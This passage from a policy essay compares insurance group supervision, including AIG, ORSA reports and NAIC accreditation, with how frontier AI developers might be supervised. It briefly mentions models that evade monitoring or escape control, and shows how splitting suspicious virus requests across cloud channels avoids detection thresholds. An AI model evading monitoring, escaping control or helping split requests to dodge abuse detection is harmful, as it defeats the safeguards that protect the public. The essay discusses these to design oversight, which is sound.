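Lawmakers could also have evaluators rotate, as bank examiners do. If two evaluators took turns on a fixed schedule, the regulator could see whether one was consistently more lenient with the same developer. With five developers each assessed twice a year, the regulator would get only ten results annually, and the models would change between turns, so a small bias would take years to detect, though a large one might show up sooner. Rotation would also give each evaluator a reason to be careful, because a rival would soon examine the same company.

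### What could replace a capital add-on?

A bank supervisor who distrusts an estimate can require a little more capital or a lot more. The extra capital costs the bank money but also makes it safer, and the supervisor can lift the requirement when the bank improves. A fine costs a firm money without making it safer. Blocking an AI model would protect the public, but a regulator may hesitate to take such a drastic step over a disputed estimate.

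Limits on how a developer uses a model come closer. If an evaluator doubts the evidence that a model will not evade monitoring, the regulator could require a person to approve each action the model takes on the company's own systems, then loosen that requirement as the evidence improves. It could similarly limit a release to a few hundred customers instead of millions.

When a developer measures a risk numerically, the regulator could widen the safety margin. Suppose a developer promises to strengthen its security once AI doubles the speed of its research. The developer estimates that AI has sped up its research 1.9 times, while an independent evaluator estimates 2.1 times. The developer's estimate is about 10% lower, so the regulator could lower the trigger by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, until the developer's estimates become more reliable. The developer would then have to strengthen its security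 now, because even its own estimate is above the new trigger.

The evaluator may be the one who is wrong, so the regulator should check both estimates against what happens later and correct the margin if necessary. The developer should submit its figure before it sees the evaluator's. Otherwise it could copy the evaluator's figure to avoid the wider margin, and the regulator would lose an independent estimate.

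## Who assesses a group of companies, and who supervises it?

A supervisor can challenge only the risks that an assessment covers, and a large firm is often a group of many separate companies. Suppose the parent of the insurer with the hurricane exposure has guaranteed a trading company's debts. An assessment of the insurer alone would show $293m of spare capital. A group-wide assessment might show that one bad year at the trading company would bankrupt the parent, damage the insurer's credit rating and drive away the insurer's customers.

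People who prefer company-level assessment reply that a policyholder has a claim on one insurer, not on the group. The group's spare capital may be in a country whose supervisor will not let it leave. If several supervisors share responsibility for the whole group, each may assume that another is watching. Both sides can cite AIG, which the US government rescued in September 2008.

### What each supervisor could see at AIG

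AIG had over $1 trillion of assets, and insurance brought in nearly 90% of its net revenue from 2004 to 2006, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed AIG's rescue. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if loans or bonds go bad. When the subsidiary stopped selling swaps on mortgage-related debt in December 2005, it had $80bn of commitments. The parent company had guaranteed them all, so buyers relied on the credit rating of the whole group. As mortgage securities lost value and AIG's rating fell, buyers demanded cash as security.

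AIG's insurers lent out bonds in return for cash, and AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. The programme peaked at $90bn. AIG had to repay or renew the loans every two weeks on average, but the mortgage securities ran for much longer and had lost value.

Most of the group's cash and easily sold assets belonged to its insurers, whose supervisors restricted transfers to the parent, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains, so the group could not simply use that money to pay. On 16 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85bn. Government support peaked at about $182bn: $89.5bn of Federal Reserve loans, $49.1bn from the Treasury, and $43.8bn for two companies set up to buy troubled assets. One borrowed $24.3bn to buy the debt behind the swaps, and the other $19.5bn to buy mortgage securities from the insurers.

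| Supervisor | What it could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State insurance supervisors | The US insurers, including their securities lending | No authority over AIG Financial Products |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | The parent and the whole group | A legal mandate to protect AIG's savings bank |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Some brokerage and investment subsidiaries | Did not supervise the parent or AIG Financial Products |
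| Foreign supervisors | AIG companies in their own countries | No authority over the parent |
| Federal Reserve | Signs of trouble in financial markets | Became acutely aware of AIG's condition only in September 2008, as GAO, Congress's auditor, found |

The OTS supervised the group because AIG owned a savings bank with $1.1bn of assets, about 0.1% of the group's total. Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, testified in *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group* that about 85% of AIG's capital was in companies that other authorities supervised. The OTS had to ask those authorities first for information about the insurers.

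The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did not face that obstacle at AIG Financial Products. Its *Targeted Review of AIG* (April 2007) found the subsidiary's risk management adequate and reported no specific concerns about the swaps. The OTS left a deeper look at subprime mortgages until 2008. According to Consumer Watchdog, OTS official Scott Polakoff later admitted that the agency should have taken "an entirely different approach" in 2004. The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that the OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risks, though it doubted that any supervisor would have prevented the build-up.

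AIG is therefore weaker evidence for group supervision than it first appears. It already had a supervisor for the whole group, but that supervisor had the wrong mandate and misjudged what it saw. The restrictions on moving cash support the company-level view, because they kept money in the insurers for policyholders. But the insurers might have lost heavily on their own mortgage securities if the government had not funded a buyer.

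### One lead state, several possible reports

In the United States, a lead state now coordinates the oversight of each insurance group and receives its ORSA. If a US state supervises a large international group worldwide, the group must file a single group report. Other groups may file several reports, as long as the reports together cover every insurer. For instance, a group that manages its life insurers separately from its property insurers can file one report for each business.

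The ORSA must cover captives too. They have few or no outside customers and are easy to leave out, but if a parent moves $200m of hurricane risk from its main insurer to a captive, the group can still lose the $200m. The ORSA must also include non-insurance businesses that pose a material risk to the insurers, a requirement that would have covered AIG Financial Products.

When a foreign authority supervises the whole group, the insurer may write a report on its US business alone, provided the lead state also receives one covering the rest of the group. If the foreign supervisor does not send that second report, the insurer should. Some users find these rules confusing, and one respondent to the NAIC's 2025 survey asked for a table showing which companies belong in each part of the report.

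### Adding up a group's capital

The group capital calculation gives supervisors a standard figure to set beside the ORSA. A training example from the NAIC has a parent that owns a life insurer, a foreign insurer and an insurance agency:

| | Capital reported | Capital without double counting | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | $50m | $12m | $1.26m |
| Life insurer | $30m | $30m | $6.00m |
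| Foreign insurer | $6m | $6m | $1.60m |
| Agency | $2m | $2m | $0.21m |
| **Total** | **$88m** | **$50m** | **$9.07m** |

The parent's $50m includes its $38m stake in the other three companies, so adding all four figures would count that money twice. The group has $50m and needs $9.07m, a ratio of 5.51. A ratio of 1 corresponds to the point at which US supervisors first intervene in an insurer.

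The insurers' capital requirements come from their own countries' rules. For the parent and the agency, the calculation sets the requirement at 10.5% of their value. A financial company that is not an insurer gets a charge of 2.5%, 5% or 10% of its average revenue over three years, depending on its risk. This could badly understate the risk of a business like AIG Financial Products. If it had revenue of $2bn a year and had sold protection on $80bn of mortgage debt, even the highest charge would be only $200m, while a 10% loss on the debt would cost it $8bn. Supervisors would have to find that risk in the ORSA, where the group chooses how to measure it.

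The calculation also rescales foreign insurers' figures. Suppose US insurers hold three times their required capital on average, while insurers in another country hold 1.5 times theirs. The calculation would treat a subsidiary there with $150m of capital and a $100m requirement as having $75m of capital and a $25m requirement. Its ratio rises to the US average of 3, and its excess stays at $50m. This makes sense if the other country's requirement is simply stricter, but if its insurers are weaker, the rescaling hides that.

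### The 2026 review against the international standard

In December 2024 the IAIS adopted the Insurance Capital Standard, a common measure for large international groups, as Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) reports. The standard treats a group as one company. The United States instead adds up each company's requirements, using a method closely related to the group capital calculation. The IAIS accepted this method as a basis for comparable results, but asked for more work on interest rates and on how early supervisors intervene.

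NAIC's *US Group Solvency Regulation Review* (2026) explains why timing is a problem. The ratio for a group's insurance business is

(a₁ + a₂ + …) ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + …)

where a is each insurer's capital and r its requirement. This is a weighted average of the insurers' own ratios, so it cannot fall below 100% unless at least one of them does. Any supervisor who sees the group fail should already be dealing with a failing insurer.

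A group can fail the international test even when every insurer in it passes its local one. For example, a group might own two life insurers, each with $120m of capital and a requirement of $100m. Interest rates then fall, which makes the insurers' long-term promises more expensive. If a valuation at current rates takes $50m off their combined capital, they have $190m against a requirement of $200m, a ratio of 95%. Local rules that react more slowly may still show both insurers above 100%. The IAIS found cases like this among US life insurance groups. The NAIC expects its newer rules for valuing life policies to respond more to interest rates, but it has no good data on how much business has moved to them.

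On 13 August an NAIC committee unanimously approved the review's final recommendations, according to NAIC's *International Insurance Relations (G) Committee Aug. 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Under them, large international life groups should report how an interest rate scenario from their ORSA would change their group ratio, and supervisors should get examples of how to discuss a falling ratio with a group. The working group removed a draft call for clarity on the ratios at which those discussions should start, after commenters questioned it. The recommendations therefore make the danger easier to see but don't specify when a supervisor must act on it.

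Public disclosure of the results is unresolved. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, argued that it would confuse investors because other countries' figures may not be comparable. The NAIC will wait for the IAIS to finish its disclosure rules, which it expected in the last quarter of 2026.

The review found the US system "a robust and credible foundation" for the international standard, but US supervisors were assessing their own system. A stronger test will come from the IAIS. *Supervisory cooperation in a fragmented world* (Miyoshi, 2026) explains that the IAIS is coordinating self-assessments by its members this year and aims to begin more intensive assessments in 2027.

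### How a group gets an international supervisor

An insurance group is internationally active if it collects premiums in at least three jurisdictions, with at least 10% from outside its home jurisdiction, and has at least $50bn of assets or $10bn of annual premiums, averaged over three years. IAIS's *ICP 23 Group-wide Supervision* counts the United States as one jurisdiction but each EU member state separately. A US group with $60bn of assets that sells in all fifty states and Canada therefore doesn't qualify, while a German group of the same size that also sells in Austria and Belgium does if those two countries provide at least a tenth of its premiums.

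Supervisors can depart from the tests in limited circumstances, for example when a group splits itself up to avoid them. A supervisor could also use this discretion to spare a favoured local company, but it must document its reasons. The IAIS's *Report on the TJA of the Implementation of the HF Supervisory Material* (2023) found that supervisors generally identified these groups well, except in one jurisdiction.

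Next, supervisors identify the head of the group, which is the company that controls all the insurers and any other businesses that endanger them. Control can be practical as well as legal, so a company that appoints the directors, sets investment plans and writes the risk policies may be the head even if another company owns more shares.

The supervisors involved then agree which of them will lead. IAIS's *ICP 25 Supervisory Cooperation and Coordination* makes the head company's home supervisor the first candidate. If several supervisors could qualify, they consider where managers make the main decisions, where the largest risks are, and which supervisor has the necessary skills and powers.

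The lead supervisor of an internationally active group must set up a supervisory college, which meets at least once a year. Its members can share information, plan joint inspections and question the group's managers together, but they cannot outvote one another. Each member remains responsible for its own decisions, and the agreement that sets up the college is not legally binding. If the lead supervisor wants a group to sell a risky business and another member disagrees, the lead supervisor can use only the powers its own country's law provides.

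AIG also had a college. From 2006 the OTS held yearly meetings with foreign and state supervisors, including a private session without the company. In January 2007 European authorities accepted OTS supervision as equivalent to their own, but this gave the OTS no new powers. Supervisors can use a college to share what they know, but if the lead supervisor has misjudged the main risk, the others may adopt the same mistake.

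### Which company would sign for an AI model?

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose other divisions put its models into search, email and phones. If only DeepMind's head signed a risk assessment, the signature would cover the tests but not what other divisions do with the model. Alphabet's chief executive could answer for every division but may know little about the tests. Requiring both signatures would solve this. DeepMind would attest to the evidence, and Alphabet would attest that every division follows the safeguards.

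OpenAI's structure separates ownership from control. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has owned only about 26% of the commercial company, but it can appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The Foundation would probably be the head of the group under the IAIS's test of practical control. The commercial company should still sign for the tests, and the committee should state whether it reviewed them and why it allowed the release. If the committee stated only that it had received a copy, that would be as weak as the American ORSA signature.

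Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are not part of its group. If each of the four investigated a customer only after 50 suspicious requests about viruses, someone could send 20 through each, 80 in total, without triggering an investigation. Anthropic's assessment should cover these channels, and its contracts should require the cloud companies to share warnings. A regulator would not need authority over the cloud companies if it could require Anthropic to do this. Insurance supervisors call this the indirect approach, in which they act on the insurer to deal with a risk elsewhere in its group.

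Risk assessments should cover internal use of a model, just as they cover captive insurers, because a model with no outside customers can still cause harm. In a conglomerate, "internal" should mean use by any company in the group. Otherwise a laboratory could give an unreleased model to thousands of engineers at a sister company, and each company could treat the other as responsible for assessing it.

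### California, Washington, Brussels or London?

Four authorities could claim to lead the supervision of a frontier developer:

| | Strongest claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their head offices there, and its law requires filings | Fines of at most $1m per violation |
| Washington | CAISI can test models and draw on classified information | Developers give access mostly by agreement |
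| Brussels | Can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Far from where most developers make decisions |
| London | Experienced testers at the AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind's head office | Has tested models by agreement with developers |

The IAIS prefers the home supervisor to lead, which points to California. The federal government would be a better leader if Congress gave CAISI legal powers, because it would then have both authority over the parent company and skilled testers. Until then, whichever one leads risks being partly in the OTS's position, responsible for a whole group but with a mandate or powers designed for something smaller.

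Some national AI institutes already cooperate. The American and British institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and later that year jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of such institutes to share methods and run joint tests. The network resembles a supervisory college whose members lack most of a supervisor's powers. They can compare results, but neither the American nor the British institute could have ordered a delay to either model's release if the joint tests had gone badly.

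AI authorities need a capable lead supervisor more than insurance supervisors do, because they are less able to protect their own territory. A supervisor in Texas could stop an AIG insurer from sending its cash to New York. The EU can keep a dangerous model off its market, but if the developer uses the model internally in San Francisco and loses control of it, the model could still attack European networks.

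## How can separate jurisdictions be brought to the same rules?

If a model that escapes in San Francisco can attack networks in Europe, each jurisdiction has a stake in the others' rules. American states have long faced a similar problem with insurers. A company based in one state can sell policies in all fifty, but its home state does most of the supervising. If that state is lenient and the insurer fails, people in other states bear much of the cost.

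Supporters of uniform rules want to stop firms from basing themselves in lenient states and states from weakening their laws to attract firms. Supporters of local variation reply that a mistake in a uniform rule affects every state at once, while states with different rules can compare them to see which work. Voters can also remove their own legislators, but not a committee of officials from other states.

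American states can base their laws on two kinds of template, uniform laws and model acts. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Uniform Laws in Kansas* (2026), uniform laws are drafted mainly to give every state the same provisions, while that goal matters less for model acts. The ORSA act is a model act, but the NAIC can use accreditation, its certification of state insurance departments, to press states to stay close to the act's text.

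### How accreditation works

Several large insurers failed in the mid-to-late 1980s, and Congress began an inquiry in May 1988. The NAIC started designing its accreditation programme that September, adopted standards in June 1989 and created a formal certification a year later, according to its *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026). Preventing federal intervention has remained part of the programme's purpose. In a brief for state legislators, the NAIC (2018) called accreditation "a key defense against federal intrusion".

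To be accredited, a state needs suitable laws in 22 areas, enough qualified staff, and sound procedures for analysing and examining insurers. In one of those areas, it must have the ORSA act or "a substantially similar law". The legal standards apply only to insurers with business in more than one state, so they leave a state free to treat purely local insurers as it likes. Most of the standards, including the one on the ORSA, also exclude health maintenance organisations.

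The review starts with another self-assessment, in which the state describes its own laws and practices. NAIC lawyers check the laws. A team, usually of three to eight reviewers, then spends three to five days at the department, reading examination files and interviewing staff. The NAIC pays the reviewers, and at least one should be a former senior regulator with no stake in the result. A committee of regulators from other states makes the decision and must explain why if it rejects the team's recommendation.

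States go through an accreditation review every five years and update their self-assessment in each year between. If a state falls short, the committee can put it on probation, which leaves it accredited, or suspend or revoke its accreditation. The committee discusses individual states in private, so outsiders may learn that a state passed without learning how narrowly.

The main incentive for states to stay accredited comes from examinations. Each state requires periodic examinations of every insurer it licenses, but it may accept another state's report if that state's insurance department was accredited at the time. Suppose an insurer is licensed in 40 states and each examination costs it $500,000. If every state examined it once in five years, it would pay $20m over that period. If the other states accepted its home state's examination, it would pay $500,000. If its home state lost accreditation,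 the insurer might have to pay for the extra examinations or move its legal home to another state. The NAIC warns legislators that insurers may leave, and insurers have a reason to give their own legislature the same warning.

The threat is probably weaker for a large state. New York went without accreditation for part of the 1990s and remained home to some of the country's biggest insurers. An insurer may find it easier to leave a small state than a major financial centre.

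As of January 2026, all fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands were accredited. This could mean that every department is competent, or that regulators are reluctant to fail their colleagues. It is hard to tell which because the meetings are closed.

Accepting one examination also means fewer people look for mistakes. If three examiners each had an independent 60% chance of finding a flaw in an insurer's hurricane model, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 94%, compared with 60% for a single examiner. To catch some of what the home state misses, the NAIC relies on its own staff, on a group of state regulators, and on supervisors in the other states where the insurer is licensed.

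### Did accreditation spread the ORSA act?

The NAIC adopted the ORSA act in September 2012 and expected every state to aim for an effective date of 1 January 2015 (PropertyCasualty360, 2012). That autumn, the journalist Thomas Whittaker reported concerns about whether states would apply the act uniformly. The NAIC (2023) gives 1 January 2015 as the date the act took effect, but many states had not enacted it by then.

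Wisconsin and Wyoming enacted their versions in 2014, Washington State in 2015, and Utah in 2017 (Utah Code, *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Act*, 2017). According to NAMIC, states had to have the act in place by 1 January 2018 to meet the accreditation standard.

The NAIC normally takes at least four years to add a law to its standards. Its members first vote on whether to propose the change, then allow a year for comment. The accreditation committee and the full membership must each approve it by 60%, so the NAIC can adopt a standard that nearly two-fifths of its members oppose. States then have two years from the following 1 January. Counting back from 2018, the final vote on the ORSA act should have come in late 2015:

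| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | NAIC adopts the model act |
| 2014 | Wisconsin and Wyoming enact it |
| 2015 | Washington enacts it; Alabama and Kansas legislators consider bills |
| Late 2015, on the normal timetable | NAIC makes it an accreditation standard |
| 2017 | Utah enacts it |
| 1 January 2018 | States need it for accreditation |

Wisconsin, Wyoming and Washington therefore seem to have acted before accreditation required it, though they may have seen the requirement coming. Wyoming had another reason. Legislative staff explained in their summary of the bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Insurance-own risk solvency model act*, that the NAIC had developed the act to comply with ICP 16, the international standard. The Alabama Legislature's *Alabama 2015 HB36 Introduced* (2015) describes the bill as "substantially similar" to the model, the same phrase that the accreditation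 standards use, which weakly suggests that its drafters had accreditation in mind.

These dates could mean either that accreditation pushed states to adopt the act or that the NAIC waited to require it until enough states supported it. The NAIC's procedures encourage waiting, since anyone proposing a new standard must report how many jurisdictions have already adopted it.

The NAIC's model bulletin on insurers' use of AI offers a rough comparison because it is not an accreditation standard. Byte Back's *States with NAIC AI Model Bulletin* lists at least 23 states and the District of Columbia that issued it between February 2024 and March 2025. Nearly half the states thus acted in just over a year without any threat to their accreditation. But a commissioner can issue a bulletin alone, while the ORSA act generally needed a vote in the legislature. The accreditation requirement probably mattered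 most in states that had no objection to the ORSA act but might never have found time to pass it.

Accreditation works slowly, as the NAIC's list of recent changes shows:

| Change in NAIC model laws | NAIC model | Accreditation standard takes effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method for life insurers' reserves | 2009 | January 2020 | 10 to 11 years |
| ORSA | 2012 | January 2018 | About 5 years |
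| Power to lead supervision of an international group | 2014 | January 2020 | 5 to 6 years |
| Reinsurance from approved foreign jurisdictions | 2019 | September 2022 | About 3 years |
| Group capital calculation | 2020 | January 2026 | 5 to 6 years |

States adopted the reinsurance rules fastest, and those were the rules with a federal deadline. Under an international agreement, the federal government had 60 months to decide whether to override state laws inconsistent with the agreement. The NAIC timed its standard to match that deadline and urged states to copy the text almost exactly, because "substantially similar" text might not satisfy federal law. The deadline gave states a strong reason to hurry, though one case cannot prove that it caused the faster adoption.

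### Who writes the law?

Critics can fairly object that accreditation lets a private association write state law. Legislators in Kansas or Indiana can reject a bill, but their state's insurers could then face dozens of extra examinations. The NAIC holds public hearings and tells governors' and legislators' associations about proposed standards, but its members are insurance commissioners, most of whom answer to voters in other states.

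The objection is strongest for the ORSA manual, because changes to it don't have to go through the four-year process. Delaware accepts every new edition automatically, because *Del. Code tit. 18 § 8403* defines the manual as the current version "as amended from time to time". Other states have kept more control by specifying a dated version. The Kansas Legislature's bill summary (2015) defines the manual as the version in effect on 1 January 2017, and the Indiana Code's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Guidance Manual* (2019) uses the version in effect on 1 January 2018.

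The 2026 request for a breakdown of capital by risk will bind Delaware insurers, but not insurers in Kansas or Indiana unless those states have updated their fixed dates. Fixing a date didn't give Kansas legislators full control either, since in 2015 they could not have read the January 2017 edition. Both states are still accredited, so the NAIC has either accepted fixed dates or persuaded the states to change them.

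New York considered departing further from the model act, which exempts smaller insurers. Hassouri and Mulhern report in *New York's Proposed ERM (Enterprise Risk Management) and ORSA* that a proposed state regulation would have made every insurer licensed there, including those based in other states, adopt a formal risk management function. A company selling in New York might then have had to change how it ran its whole business, whatever its home state required.

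Insurers want uniformity partly to prevent this. NAMIC accepts the ORSA act in a state only if the legislature mirrors the model, keeps the size thresholds and preserves the confidentiality clause. NAMIC had won those terms in the national negotiations. A state that wanted to publish ORSA reports after an insurer failed would have to depart from the model text, so uniformity also makes it harder to try improvements.

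### Peer review without accepted examinations

The IAIS reviews its members too, but it cannot withhold a benefit as definite as having their examinations accepted elsewhere. Many supervisors stayed out of its peer review or fell short of the basic ORSA standard. The contrast with the 53 accredited US jurisdictions suggests that such a benefit may help, but the countries in the IAIS sample also differ from one another far more than US states do in wealth, law and staffing.

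Countries could offer one another something similar by accepting each other's reports. But according to PropertyCasualty360, the United States agreed to accept foreign ORSA reports that covered an insurer's US operations before any foreign supervisor had agreed to accept an American one. This saved insurers some work, but the United States gave up something it could have traded for acceptance of American reports abroad.

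### State AI laws and the threat of federal pre-emption

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. The California and New York laws are similar in substance, but New York's has higher penalties for repeat violations and requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's normally allows 15 days.

If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027 and nobody is in imminent danger, it must report to New York by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. It can send both states the same report by the New York deadline. Differences like this add little work, and the stricter deadline becomes the national one in practice. A serious conflict would arise if one state made developers publish details of a test that another state wanted kept secret.

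Congress could end the differences through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. By early December 2026 it had not pre-empted these three laws, and the revised FRONTIER bill would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

AI developers also have less to gain from a lenient home state than insurers do, at least for models they sell. New York can apply its law to a Texas developer that offers a model to New Yorkers, but it may be unable to regulate a model that the developer uses only inside its Texas offices. States therefore need common rules for internal use more than for public release. They could each set their own rules on local matters, such as how a school uses a chatbot, much as the NAIC leaves out insurers that operate in only one state.

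### What could take the place of accepted examinations?

States could accept one another's tests and reviews of AI models, but at present this would save developers almost no work. The existing laws mostly require documents, and a developer can easily send the same document to a second state's office.

This would change if states began to require independent testing. Suppose ten states each required three weeks of testing before release, one after another. Testing would take 30 weeks, and a developer that finishes a model every two months would have about three newer ones by the end. If all ten states accepted a single test, the developer would save 27 weeks. Developers would then have a strong reason to want their home state's testing office to stay certified, just as insurers want their state to stay accredited.

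AI has no equivalent of the NAIC to do the certifying. Three states are also too few for peer review, because each would soon be reviewed by officials it had just judged, giving them all a reason to be lenient. Reviewers from CAISI or foreign AI institutes could help, since they would have no state law of their own to defend.

Congress could instead let a state keep its authority if the state's own programme met a federal minimum, and apply federal rules everywhere else. It could also share classified test results only with certified state offices. The reinsurance rules suggest that states act faster when they might lose control of a subject. But federal officials who dislike state regulation could set conditions that no state would meet.

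Whichever body sets the standards could not take four years over each change, because a developer that releases a model every two months would release 24 in that time. A law could refer to a technical manual, as the ORSA act does, and let new editions take effect after 90 days unless the state objects. Legislators would then have a chance to read each edition, which Kansas did not have in 2015, but would not need to pass a new law each time a test became obsolete.

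Certification would also have to be quick to remove. Under the NAIC's rules, a state that appeals a suspension remains fully accredited until the appeal ends. If an AI testing office had stopped looking for dangerous capabilities, it could clear several models during an appeal, and every state that accepted its tests would be relying on those results. Other states should be able to stop accepting the office's new results as soon as the appeal begins.
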